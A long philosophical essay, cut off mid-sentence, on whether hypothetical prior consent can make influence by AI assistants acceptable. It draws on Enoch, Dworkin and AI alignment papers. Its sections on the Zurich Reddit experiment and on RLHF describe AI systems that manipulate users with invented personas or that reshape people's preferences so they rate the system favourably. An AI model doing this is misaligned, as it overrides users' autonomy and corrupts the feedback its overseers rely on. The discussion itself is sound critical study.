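# Hypothetical Prior Consent as a Test of Acceptable Influence

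## What the test asks, and why it asks before the influence

Under the prior-consent test, a way of influencing someone is acceptable for that person only if they agree to it, or would agree to it, before the influence begins. The idea comes from medical ethics, which began to require patients' consent to treatment during the twentieth century. Artificial intelligence researchers have adopted the test because systems that recommend, advise and converse also change what their users believe and want.

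Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he is about to put all his savings into the shares of one company. The assistant could show him figures on how often single companies fail. It could flatter him by saying that a man of his judgment surely sees the danger. Or it could pose as a retired broker who once did the same and lost his house. Each of these is an influence technique, meaning a describable method of changing what someone believes, wants or does. If all three would lead him to spread his money, we can't distinguish them by their results. The prior-consent test distinguishes them by whether he would have let the assistant use each method if someone had described it to him last week.

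Something close to this happened on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Retraction Watch (2025) reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that University of Zurich researchers had posted AI-written comments there for months without disclosing it. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Simon Willison reproduced on his blog part of a prompt the researchers had planned to use. It told the model not to lie about facts and real events but allowed it to make up a persona. It also listed reasoning, evidence, emotional appeals, personal stories and rapport as strategies to choose from, depending on the tone of the other person's opinion.

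The researchers pointed out, correctly, that people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. But nobody had asked those people whether they would accept arguments that used invented life stories, and Willison found it abhorrent that a made-up anecdote could have influenced his opinion. The university defended the project by its results, saying that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The moderators objected that the researchers had not asked beforehand.

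### The incentive to change the approver

The test relies on a person's ex ante judgment of an influence, made before undergoing it, rather than their ex post judgment, made afterwards. Some influences change the standards by which people judge, so a favourable ex post judgment may itself be a product of the influence.

This is a practical problem for AI systems because developers train them on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. The first model can raise its score by giving better answers or by changing the people whose preferences determine the score.

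Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this incentive a mathematical form. Most training methods assume one fixed reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function depend on the person's state of mind, written $\theta$, which the system's own actions can alter. In their toy example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now scores an exposure at −100. That one exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each exposure at +100. If $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that Bob in state $\theta$ gives to step $t$, the best policy depends on which Bob does the scoring:

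- Bob at each moment, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$. The first exposure costs 100 and every later one earns 100, so after three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist pays from the third step on.
- Bob as he ends up, $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)$, where $H$ marks the end of the interaction. The converted Bob approves even of the exposure that converted him, so influence pays at once.
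- Bob as he starts out, $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$. Every exposure costs 100, and the system does best to leave him alone.

Carroll and colleagues read standard RLHF as resembling the case in which the final Bob keeps score, since annotators rate an answer after they have read it. An answer can then win by flattery, by an air of authority or by hiding information. They also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does, so it soothes her, and in the end she is sincerely content. She gives what writers on the subject call endorsement, a person's own approval of an influence or of the change it made. The Alice who made the request might have been horrified. (Scoring everything by the starting self brings troubles of its own,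 since people also change their minds for good reasons.)

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that RLHF may reward models for manipulating users. Data from real use are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that could leave users with distorted beliefs, value judgments that were not their own, or actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, distortion of beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such effects got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Some users who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

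The ratings do not show that the influence produced the approval. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that many people may simply want to defer to an assistant, and those people might have said yes beforehand too. Asking the same people before the conversation would help distinguish the two explanations.

The test asks before the influence so that the influence cannot have shaped the answer. But the wording of the question can still shape it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats every attempt to elicit a preference as an intervention in it, and cites the finding that people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Similarly, "May the assistant tell you a story that helps you invest sensibly?" and "May the assistant lie to you about its past?" can describe the same technique, but they are unlikely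 to get the same answer.

When someone uses a system every day, it is also hard to say when "before" was. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that a recommender system could first change users' attitudes to being changed and then change them with their permission. They leave open how easily it could do this. Klenk (2025), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, imagines a system that brings its users to regard covert influence and induced mistakes as legitimate persuasion. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, states more generally that a decision that was never truly the person's own does not amount to consent, however well informed the person is. So an ex ante judgment has to come before the technique in question and also be free of whatever the same system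 did earlier to prepare the answer.

### Versions of the test

Anyone who applies the test has to decide whether to ask people or only imagine asking them, how much a single answer covers, and whose answer counts. These choices are independent, so two people who both speak of prior consent may mean quite different procedures.

Actual prior consent is agreement that a person gives before the influence. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person did not give but would give under stated conditions. The most important condition here is knowledge. The informed counterfactual is the hypothetical consent a person would give if they knew the relevant facts about the technique. For the man with the savings, those facts would include that the broker does not exist. This form of consent is modeled on informed consent in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes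 consent as fully informed when a competent person has received full disclosure, understands all of it and agrees voluntarily.

Real agreement often falls short of that standard. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025), which deals with interface designs that work against their users, considers the view that open manipulation is ethical if people knowingly sign up for it. It cautions that users and engineers may both fail to understand the consequences, and gives digital addiction as an example. The hypothetical test avoids this problem by assuming that the person is informed, but somebody must then work out what that better-informed person would say. Philosophers also dispute whether agreement that nobody gave can justify anything.

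The scope of an answer depends on how the question describes the technique. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person consents to an act "under a certain description". A man who lets a physician touch him as part of a cancer examination has agreed only to that. A description can cover one occasion (this story, this afternoon) or a whole class (personal stories, true or invented). General prior consent is agreement in advance to a class of techniques without knowing which one will be used or when. It is attractive because some techniques stop working once the person knows they are coming. The Zurich researchers said they kept silent for this reason, since disclosure would have made their study unfeasible. A commenter on the Retraction Watch article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, argued that even when a particular secret has to be kept, one can still ask people whether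 they accept secrets of that type. The researchers could have asked the forum in general terms whether it would tolerate deceptive posts for research, though the commenter expected it to say no.

It is easier to imagine someone giving general consent to milder methods, such as nudges. A nudge steers a person's choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any or changing incentives much. One example is a default, the option that takes effect unless the person picks another. The man's savings app, for instance, could have put new deposits in a broad fund unless he chose otherwise. He could have agreed to defaults like this years earlier without knowing where he would encounter them.

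The test, read plainly, requires an answer from the person who will be influenced. When a patient cannot answer, medicine relies on an advance directive, which is a statement of wishes the patient made earlier, or on a proxy who decides for the patient. In other cases the person can answer, but being asked is tiresome. *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (2023) describes someone in a hurry who asks an assistant for the weather. When the weather app requests access to the contact list, the user agrees, against their true preference, just to get the forecast. The paper proposes predicting this user's answer from those of other users with similar attitudes to privacy. The assistant can even skip the question if the user has already agreed to let it decide such things. That agreement is actual, general consent, and using the estimate depends on it. Without it,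 the man with the savings could be flattered just because people like him do not mind.

### Agreeing to a method and approving of a result

A person can be glad of a change and still object to how it came about. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) made this point early in the AI literature, in *Recognising the importance of preference change*. They define preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or not, that brings about a liking or disliking, and they separate two attitudes that people have towards their own preferences. A meta-preference is about what one's preferences are or will be, such as a prejudiced person's wish to be rid of the prejudice. A preference-change preference is about how a preference is formed. Franklin and colleagues hold that this matters even when the person wanted to have the new preference. They cite the argument that subliminal techniques violate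 autonomy because they leave people unable to understand why they want what they want, whereas learning and deliberate work on one's own character do not.

Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on mushroom dishes. That author would welcome the change but would not necessarily accept every way of bringing it about, such as a covert advertising campaign. People can also accept a method without wanting the result. Someone who agrees to read the best case against her own opinion may well hope that it fails to persuade her.

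Illustrations of manipulation often obscure the difference between method and outcome by pairing a good method with a good outcome. Google DeepMind (2026) contrasts a model that uses facts to help a person make a healthier decision with a model that frightens the person into a harmful decision. The test is more useful when a bad method has a good outcome, or the reverse, as when fear leads to the healthier choice. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) has separate headings for harm from the process of persuasion and harm from its outcome. It also divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which uses facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents things. Rational persuasion can still lead to harm, since a person persuaded by good arguments to serve a child a nutritious meal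 may not know of the child's allergy. The two kinds of persuasion can also occur together, as when a fitness coach cites medical evidence and also shames clients about their bodies.

El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly submit to persuasion in coaching and weight management. Unlike a classification of techniques, which sorts a coach's methods the same way for every client, the prior-consent test lets each client decide which methods are acceptable. For example, a client who wants to be shamed into going to the gym can say so.

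Not all later work keeps the question on the method and asks it beforehand, but Ashton and Franklin's does both. Under their idea of preference-change consent, a recommender system that could foresee how an item would change a user would ask before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers before they watch, though those warnings describe the film's content rather than its effect on the viewer. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposed that the European Union's AI law prohibit systems that purposefully distort people's preferences as well as their behaviour, because a distortion today may change conduct only much later.

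Other writers ask which changes of preference an AI system should go along with. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that appeals to informed preferences can work when people learn something new, but give no guidance when values shift through drift, choice or personal transformation, since the later values are then no better informed than the earlier ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that telling legitimate changes from illegitimate ones requires knowing the mechanism behind each, and reports that this mechanism was hard to recover for individuals, even from choices they had made repeatedly over time. This is a further reason to settle the method of influence in advance, because there may be no way to identify it afterwards.

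Kanwal and Tran go furthest towards something an engineer could build. They turn meta-preferences into limits on what a system may do, and one of these, reflective endorsement, takes the form

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole course of events, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end of it, $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person then is with what happened, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction allowed under the rule. The outcome is judged afterward, from the converted Bob's standpoint, so a system could satisfy the rule by changing $\theta_T$ until the dissatisfaction disappeared. A separate limit on how far and how fast the system may shift preferences, relative to a chosen baseline, restricts this. Neither limit involves asking the person about the method in advance.

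Klenk's research agenda lists the questions that remain once the method is known: whether consent can make manipulation permissible, whether people do consent to it, and in what circumstances. Its example is a personal health assistant that uses manipulative tactics because they are effective. Some users might adopt such an assistant willingly.

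## Whether consent that was never given can justify influence

An unconscious patient arrives at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors usually need consent for a transfusion, but she can't give it. Most people think the doctor may go ahead anyway, because she would surely have agreed if she had been awake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a legal version of this idea called substituted judgment, under which whoever decides for the patient must work out what she would have wanted.

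Someone who wants to influence other people can reason the same way. The man with the savings never agreed to hear from an invented broker, but perhaps he would have agreed if he had known how much he stood to lose. Many philosophers think hypothetical consent can justify very little, so this may not excuse the broker.

The best-known objection comes from political philosophy. John Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own talents, tastes and ambitions, and he called this imaginary situation the original position. In *The Original Position* (1973), Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Even if everyone would choose Rawls's principles in the original position, he argued, that alone gives no reason to enforce them against people who never actually chose them.

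Suppose you own a painting and do not know that it is valuable. On Monday you would have sold it for $100, but nobody made an offer. On Tuesday you learn what it is worth. Dworkin points out that no court could fairly make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday. If you had actually sold it on Monday, the sale would normally stand. Unlike hypothetical agreement, actual agreement can still bind you after you learn more.

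In another of Dworkin's examples, two people are in the middle of a hand of poker when they find that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing in the hand. The other refuses because he is about to win, although before the game he would have accepted a rule that hands dealt from a short deck are thrown in. For Dworkin, the argument for the rule is that it is fair and sensible, and the winner's hypothetical agreement adds nothing to that argument. Sometimes hypothetical agreement doesn't even point to an argument. The winner might have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted to play, in which case he is lucky that nobody insisted on it. Similarly, a person might accept manipulative advertising in exchange for a free AI assistant. If the company never proposed that condition to her, the fact that she would have agreed gives it no right to manipulate her.

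Dworkin makes an exception for the transfusion. If an unconscious, bleeding man would have agreed to it, that helps to justify the doctor, even if the man later has a religious conversion and condemns what the doctor did. When the doctor acted, the man was already inclined to accept a transfusion in those circumstances, so he lost nothing when the doctor did not consult him. The invented broker is closer to the painting, since the man with the savings would agree to the broker only if he knew things he does not know.

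### An argument in five steps

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, divides the suspicion into two worries. One is that consent is a power, and a power has to be exercised to have any effect. Your telling me that I may use your car changes what I may do, but the fact that you would have told me so under other conditions seems to change nothing, just as hypothetical water does not quench thirst.

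The other worry begins with why the unconscious patient would have agreed. Presumably she wants to go on living, fears death, and cares about people and projects that she would lose. But those already look like good reasons to give her the blood, so it is unclear what her imaginary consent adds. Enoch sets this out as what he calls the Transitivity Argument:

1. A moral result, such as the doctor's being allowed to give the transfusion, holds in virtue of the person's hypothetical consent.
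2. The person would give that consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons.
3. "In virtue of" is transitive: if A holds in virtue of B, and B in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So the moral result holds in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. So the hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the moral result.

A defender of hypothetical consent believes the first premise, so they have to find a fault later in the argument. Denying the second would mean holding that the person would consent for no reason at all, which Enoch finds implausible. Of the endless situations we could imagine, we pick the one in which the patient is awake, or informed, or rational, because it makes her more sensitive to the considerations that matter.

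The third premise is open to a subtler challenge. Suppose the patient would agree only because she obeys anyone in a white coat. Her obedience causally explains her consent, but it is not a good reason to give her a transfusion. "In virtue of" would then mean different things in the first and second premises, so the two could not be combined. Enoch accepts this for some cases but doesn't rest his defence on it, because in others, such as that of the citizen who would accept the state's authority if he were rational, the relation is one of good reasons in both premises.

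So he grants everything down to line 4 and attacks the step to line 5. He suggests that consent may work like solubility. Several different physical structures could make a substance soluble in water. If a biological process needs only that the substance dissolve, then solubility is the best explanation of that process, even though some physical structure always underlies it. Similarly, the patient might agree from fear of death, love of her family, obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her in roughly all the cases in which she would agree, and only in those, whatever her reason, then her hypothetical consent helps to justify the treatment, even though some further reason always underlies it. Actual consent works the same way, since we don't usually ask why somebody said yes.

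This seems plausible for many kinds of influence. A writer might accept blunt criticism from an assistant because it saves time, because she distrusts praise or because she enjoys a fight, and the assistant hardly needs to know which. But Enoch claims only to have shown that the Transitivity Argument is inconclusive. Anyone who relies on hypothetical consent still has to show that the person's reasons don't matter under the particular hypothetical condition being used. Enoch expects this to be easier for "if she had been awake" or "if he had been informed" than for "if he had been rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking what there is good reason to accept.

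For the same reason, he thinks the argument is especially damaging to David Estlund's theory of normative consent, in which the question is whether the person morally ought to have agreed. For example, a juror who refuses to hear the defence ought to agree to hear it. But her duty as a juror already explains why the lawyer may try to change her mind, so the consent she should have given seems redundant.

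### Permission and evidence

Even if the Transitivity Argument succeeds, hypothetical consent could still be useful as evidence. Enoch compares it to asking "What would Jesus do?", which a Christian can use as a guide without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Tom Dougherty suggested to him that some everyday cases are like this, such as gently touching a sleeping passenger to wake them at the last stop.

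If consent is a permission, a person's agreement changes what others may do to her, even when she is foolish to agree. If consent is evidence, her agreement matters only as an indicator of something else, and a better indicator can replace it. A prediction based on the answers of similar users may be very good evidence, but it isn't permission. The same is true of asking other people whether they would have agreed to take part in a deceptive study.

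If we treat hypothetical consent as evidence that an influence is acceptable, we also have a straightforward reason to imagine the person as better informed than she is. Enoch's earlier article *Why Idealize?* (2005) compares this to making sure that a watch has a charged battery. A commenter quotes the passage beneath Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong. We want the battery charged because the watch is supposed to track a time that does not depend on its reading. If the reading itself determined the time, a weak battery would not matter. Likewise, if a person's agreement is what makes an influence permissible, we need some further reason to replace her actual answer with the one she would give if she were better informed.

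Enoch therefore proposes a test for when we may idealise. We ask why we cared about the actual thing, and then whether the idealised version serves that purpose. Hypothetical water fails because we wanted water to quench our thirst, which it can't do. Whether hypothetical consent passes depends on why actual consent matters, and he expects the answer to vary by context.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, adds that Dworkin's objection applies only where consent was supposed to matter in the first place. Most moral principles do not depend on consent. The principle against needless harm, for example, binds people who never agreed to it. So a philosopher who derives moral principles from what idealised people would choose does not claim that anyone has given permission, and it is no objection that nobody did. One could similarly argue that lying to persuade is wrong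 because people choosing rules for persuasion under fair conditions would forbid it. That would give one rule for everybody, though, whereas the prior-consent test lets each person answer differently. In politics, where actual consent does seem relevant, Stark argues in *Hypothetical Consent and Political Legitimacy* that hypothetical consent may make an arrangement legitimate even if it cannot create an obligation.

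Stark also distinguishes hypothetical consent from two kinds of actual consent that resemble it. The first is consent to something that may never happen, such as a promise to drive a friend to the airport if her car is still in the shop. General prior consent to a class of techniques is of this kind. The second is tacit consent, in which a real act, such as accepting a benefit, stands for the agreement. A company that cites a user's continued use of its product is claiming tacit consent, and it needs to show that the continued use really signified agreement.

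### The patients who would refuse

To find out what hypothetical consent contributes, Enoch replaces the original patient with a Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids transfusions. Both patients are unconscious, so neither has consented, and he stipulates that survival would be equally good for both. Yet giving blood to the second patient seems troubling in a way that giving it to the first did not. Judith Jarvis Thomson had suggested that if the doctor should hold back, this is because the transfusion would be bad for such a patient. Enoch replies that the patient herself might admit that it would be good for her, since she objects to it as forbidden rather than as bad for her.

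He then adds a man who refuses transfusions because needles terrify him. Enoch judges that a doctor may treat this man when he is unconscious, even though the man would have refused if awake. But Enoch is unsure about the unconscious Christian Scientist. The simplest version of the hypothetical test has trouble explaining this difference, because both patients would have refused.

Imagining them as rational does not explain the difference. Even if a rational version of the man would lose his fear and a rational version of the woman would lose her faith, their cases still seem unlike. How they would feel afterwards does not explain it either. Enoch allows that the Christian Scientist might be perfectly happy to have received the blood, since her religion may forbid the act without counting her survival as bad, yet the difference remains. It also seems much worse for the doctor to consider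 hiding the transfusion from her than from him.

Enoch explains the difference between the two refusals using Harry Frankfurt's idea of higher-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. The Christian Scientist wants to refuse blood and also wants to be someone who refuses it, whereas the frightened man would gladly be rid of his fear. Overriding her refusal therefore attacks who she is much more than overriding his attacks who he is.

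The Transitivity Argument can be raised again here. Perhaps only her deep commitments matter, and what she would have agreed to adds nothing. Enoch has two answers. The first is that different commitments would have the same effect (a Jehovah's Witness would refuse too), and what they have in common is that the patient would act on them. The second is the case of a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is unconscious but who, if awake and facing death, would have given in and asked for the blood. His case would be just like the steadfast believer's if only commitments mattered, and just like that of a patient with no religious objection if only hypothetical consent did. Enoch has no clear verdict, but he suspects that the case differs from both, so that commitments and consent both matter.

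### Having the last word

So far the argument has concerned one kind of autonomy, which Enoch calls non-alienation: living in accordance with one's own deep commitments. People also care about what he calls sovereignty, having the final say over a matter in one's own life. At dinner, Enoch's daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him for the sake of his health. He appreciates her concern, but if he insists and she still refuses, she wrongs him in a small way. None of his deep commitments concerns salt, but he has the right to decide how much goes on his food. Enoch argues in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020) that consent matters by and large because autonomy does, and that non-alienation and sovereignty usually go together, though a person can have one without the other.

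They come apart among the patients, as follows:

| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Is sovereignty at stake? | Is non-alienation at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | would agree if awake | hardly | no |
| Unconscious, fears needles | would refuse if awake | hardly | no |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | would refuse if awake | hardly | yes |
| Conscious, fears needles | refuses | yes | no |
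| Conscious Christian Scientist | refuses | yes | yes |

Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is non-alienation. We respect people's commitments by treating them as they would agree to be treated under conditions that bring out those commitments. But hypothetical consent is irrelevant when the concern is sovereignty. If the decision is mine and I have made it, it does not matter that I would have decided otherwise under better conditions.

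His clearest case is sex. When someone has said no, the fact that she would have consented under other conditions never makes it permissible to go ahead. This holds even if she refused for a reason she would disown, as the frightened patient disowns his fear. He thinks much the same of political authority, since a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if its policies matched everyone's deepest commitments.

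The distinction also helps with a weakness in earlier defences. Arthur Kuflik had linked hypothetical consent to autonomy but, as Enoch complains, did not explain how anyone can respect a person's authority by following a decision the person never made. Enoch thinks that following such a decision can respect the person's commitments, but not their authority. He agrees with Kuflik that hypothetical consent can be relevant without being necessary or sufficient for anything. In his example, someone who thinks boxing is immoral may still think a punch in the ring is less wrong because the other boxer agreed to fight. Hypothetical consent might likewise make an act less wrong without making it right.

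### Three people who would rather not hear a story

Enoch's account also applies to persuasion, though he does not discuss it in these terms. For example, three people might each plan to put all their savings into one company. An assistant could tell each of them the true and moving story of a family that lost its home that way, but none of them has agreed to hear such a story.

The first is an actuary who believes decisions about money should rest on figures. She has spent years teaching herself to discount anecdotes, and she would refuse the story on principle. The second is a retired teacher who would refuse because he cries easily and finds it embarrassing, though he wishes he minded less. The third is a nurse who has told the assistant not to try to persuade her.

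The actuary resembles the Christian Scientist, because the story would move her in a way she has worked to prevent. Telling it would go against her deep commitments even if it saved her money and she was grateful later. The teacher's reluctance is more like the fear of needles, so the story is less of an affront to him. The nurse has decided how the assistant may treat her, so it hardly matters whether her refusal is deep or shallow. The assistant can't answer her by pointing out that she would welcome the story in a calmer mood.

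The assistant has some room to interpret what the nurse said. Enoch discusses a composer who seems to have made a mistake in a score. Correcting it may respect her authority over the music, unless she is insisting that the note is right. Similarly, the nurse may have meant only that she was tired of talking about shares that evening. The assistant can ask her whether the ban still holds, but it can't decide for itself that she didn't mean it.

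The teacher is awake, which makes his case harder to judge than the one Enoch was confident about, that of an unconscious patient whom nobody could consult. Enoch says only that treating a conscious patient who fears needles may be permissible, and that some objection remains because the patient ought to have a say. People who talk to an assistant can nearly always answer a question. If the assistant doesn't ask because it predicts a yes, it treats them like the absent colleague in an example Enoch takes from Japa Pallikkathayil. The colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent it if you took the book without asking.

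Somebody also has to judge whether a refusal is deep. In the medical examples a philosopher stipulates the answer, but in real persuasion the judge would often be the persuader, who gains by treating every refusal as mere embarrassment. Enoch raises a version of this problem when he says that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. The same caution seems right for a company whose assistant is trying to sell something.

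### A nudge that its target would welcome

If hypothetical consent can answer the concern about non-alienation, it should work best for an influence that also leaves sovereignty intact. Nudges seem to fit, because they remove no options. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), Enoch argues that even such a nudge leaves something missing.

Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher, that this is important to him, and that he has trouble resisting bacon. The owner of his cafeteria knows that people tend to take what they see at eye level and so puts the bacon lower down. Enoch can still take it without added difficulty, so he keeps the final say. The nudge pushes him towards his own deep commitment, so it doesn't alienate him from anything. We can easily suppose that he would have agreed to the arrangement. Yet it seems to fall short of how one autonomous person should deal with another.

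His diagnosis relies on an analogy with archery. A skilled archer can hit the target by luck, because a gust of wind carried the arrow there. She has shown skill and hit the target, but not because of her skill, so the achievement is incomplete. In the same way, full autonomy requires that people live by their commitments because they decided to. When a customer who keeps kosher passes up the bacon without being nudged, a good explanation is that he keeps kosher and the choice was his. If the owner has nudged him, a good explanation has to mention where the owner put the bacon.

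This loss comes in degrees. If hardly anyone leaves a default savings plan, the default explains nearly all of the saving and the person's own choice explains very little. If the default has only a weak effect, the person's choice explains more. Ordinary persuasion can involve some loss too. Enoch gives the example of an employer who presents sound reasons for saving more, but in a deep voice because she knows people trust deep voices. Her employees respond partly to the reasons and partly to the voice.

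By contrast, telling him that a dish contains bacon does not make his choice less autonomous, even though it also helps explain why he doesn't eat the dish. The information influences him through his reasoning, and how someone delivered it plays no part in the explanation. The same is true of giving the man with the savings figures on how often companies fail. But an assistant that deliberately showed him the figures when he was tired would also be using his tiredness to influence him.

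Defenders of nudging reply that the cafeteria has to put the bacon somewhere, so there is no neutral arrangement to compare with. Enoch agrees that every choice has countless causes. But he thinks the owner's intention to steer him makes the placement stand out in the explanation of his choice, whereas an accidental placement usually would not. This is the weakest part of his account, because what stands out in an explanation depends on who is asking and why, and he says himself that the details are unclear.

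A nudge that upsets autonomy need not be wrong. Enoch suggests that upsetting autonomy makes a nudge wrong, before we weigh other considerations, only when the relationship includes a duty not to influence the other person in that way. Someone who always waits until after a good dinner to bring up holidays with a partner may owe that partner more openness than a cafeteria owner owes a customer. Enoch thinks many nudges that people know about and have consented to are not wrong even in this limited sense, although they still leave people short of full autonomy.

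Actual consent can restore some of the link between a person's decision and the result of a nudge. If she knowingly walks into a cafeteria with a sign saying that it nudges its customers, that choice is part of why she ends up with a salad. Hypothetical consent can't restore any of this link because, as Enoch notes in the earlier article, something that never happened has no effects. So if a savings app asks its users whether it may set defaults for them, their answer adds to their autonomy, but correctly guessing that answer would not.

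### How informed the imagined person should be

The informed counterfactual is what a person would agree to if they knew the relevant facts. Philosophers have long used a similar device in theories of well-being. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. The marriage would not benefit her. On full-information accounts, therefore, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, including what each would be like.

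Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach "unworkable". Gwern outlines a reconstruction of his argument, which concerns how anyone could acquire so much information. Some experiences teach things that no description conveys, so it seems that the imagined adviser has to live each possible life. If the adviser lives them in sequence and remembers them all, the later lives will not be the ones the person would have had, since nobody who has lived ten worldly lives can then live a sheltered one as a sheltered person does. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, the adviser will reach a separate verdict in each life, and if the verdicts conflict, it is hard to say which is the adviser's.

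Connie Rosati raised two related objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review of her article. The first concerns a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed adviser would need empathy to grasp how this makes them feel, which the woman herself may lack. The adviser might then want her to be gentler, but she may not care what the adviser wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary version of himself who loves it would order the chocolate pie. Rosati's second objection is that an adviser who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference for either.

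These objections are about what is good for people, and they are more serious when the question is consent. A wise stranger might give you excellent advice but can't give permission on your behalf. If vivid information turns you into someone with different feelings and concerns, it is unclear whose consent we have described.

Several replies weaken the objections without removing them. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu argues against Rosati that a person's ideals are among their motives. If the blunt woman wants to become kinder, her adviser's view does connect with something she cares about. A commenter on Gwern's post proposes that if some informed versions of a person would choose one life and some another, we should conclude neither life is better for her. That may be acceptable for well-being, but it is less helpful for consent, because a persuader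 who learns that the person's informed versions disagree has not received permission.

The best reply is to require the person to know less. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only if "fully informed" means knowing everything about one's options, and that Rosati might accept an account limited to what the person is capable of knowing. Mark Murphy, whom Gwern quotes, suggests that a more modest condition could escape both Rosati's criticisms and Sobel's. Consent to influence rarely requires more than a modest condition. The man with the savings would have to know what the method is, whether it involves any falsehood, who stands to gain and how it tends to affect people. Learning that the broker does not exist would not turn him into a different person. We can also tell him these things and ask whether he consents, which nobody can do with an adviser who has lived every possible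 life.

But the facts we imagine him knowing have to be about the technique. If we also imagine that he knows how risky his investment is, the test becomes far too easy to pass. Enoch discusses a case adapted from John Stuart Mill, in which you are about to step onto a bridge you don't know is dangerous, and I hold you back. If you had known about the bridge, you would have agreed to this or changed your plans. By the same reasoning, a man who understood the risk to his savings might consent to having his ignorant self saved from it by almost any means, including an invented broker.

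In Enoch's example, I can't warn you in time, perhaps because we share no language and the interpreter hasn't arrived. This limits how far the reasoning applies, because an assistant talking with the man is rarely in that position. It can tell him about the risk, and he can then decide knowing what the persuader wanted to imagine he knew.

Modest information works less well for techniques whose effects are hard to picture in advance. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, imagines Jackie, who is happily married and does not know that her husband is having an affair with her sister. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and judges that woman's life pitiable. When she later learns of the affair, she may disagree with her earlier judgment because she now gives more weight to her friendships and projects. Campbell asks whether her first judgment was impartial or hasty, and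 whether her later one is more perceptive or a defence against pain. Similarly, someone who reads that a companion chatbot will make her dependent on it may find the prospect pitiable, but may see it differently after a year of talking to one.

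## Whose judgment counts when the influence changes the judge

One woman refuses to try a companion chatbot because she does not want to depend on it, though she would have been glad to have it after a year of use. Another signs up eagerly and regrets it a year later. Whether either woman would judge the chatbot's influence acceptable depends on whether we ask her before or after a year of using it.

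The later answer comes from someone who knows what happened, which is a reason to trust it, but the influence may have produced her approval, as with Bob the converted conspiracy theorist. Influence can also produce regret, as when a cult teaches a member to regret a marriage she entered freely. The earlier answer avoids this problem, but it may rest on ignorance or prejudice. People forecast their own reactions imperfectly. Some psychiatric patients come to approve of treatment they resisted, while others never do.

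The earlier answer may not even be stable. For *Moral Change or Noise?*, researchers asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each person answered 60 such questions per session, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the questions were repeated. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard, even though nobody was trying to persuade them in between. So a person's view before an influence is not always a fixed baseline for measuring how much the influence changed it.

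### Deferring to a later belief

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this conflict, in which only beliefs change. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed the Reflection principle, under which you should treat your future self as an expert. If $Cr_0$ is your confidence now and $Cr_1$ is your confidence at some later time, the principle is

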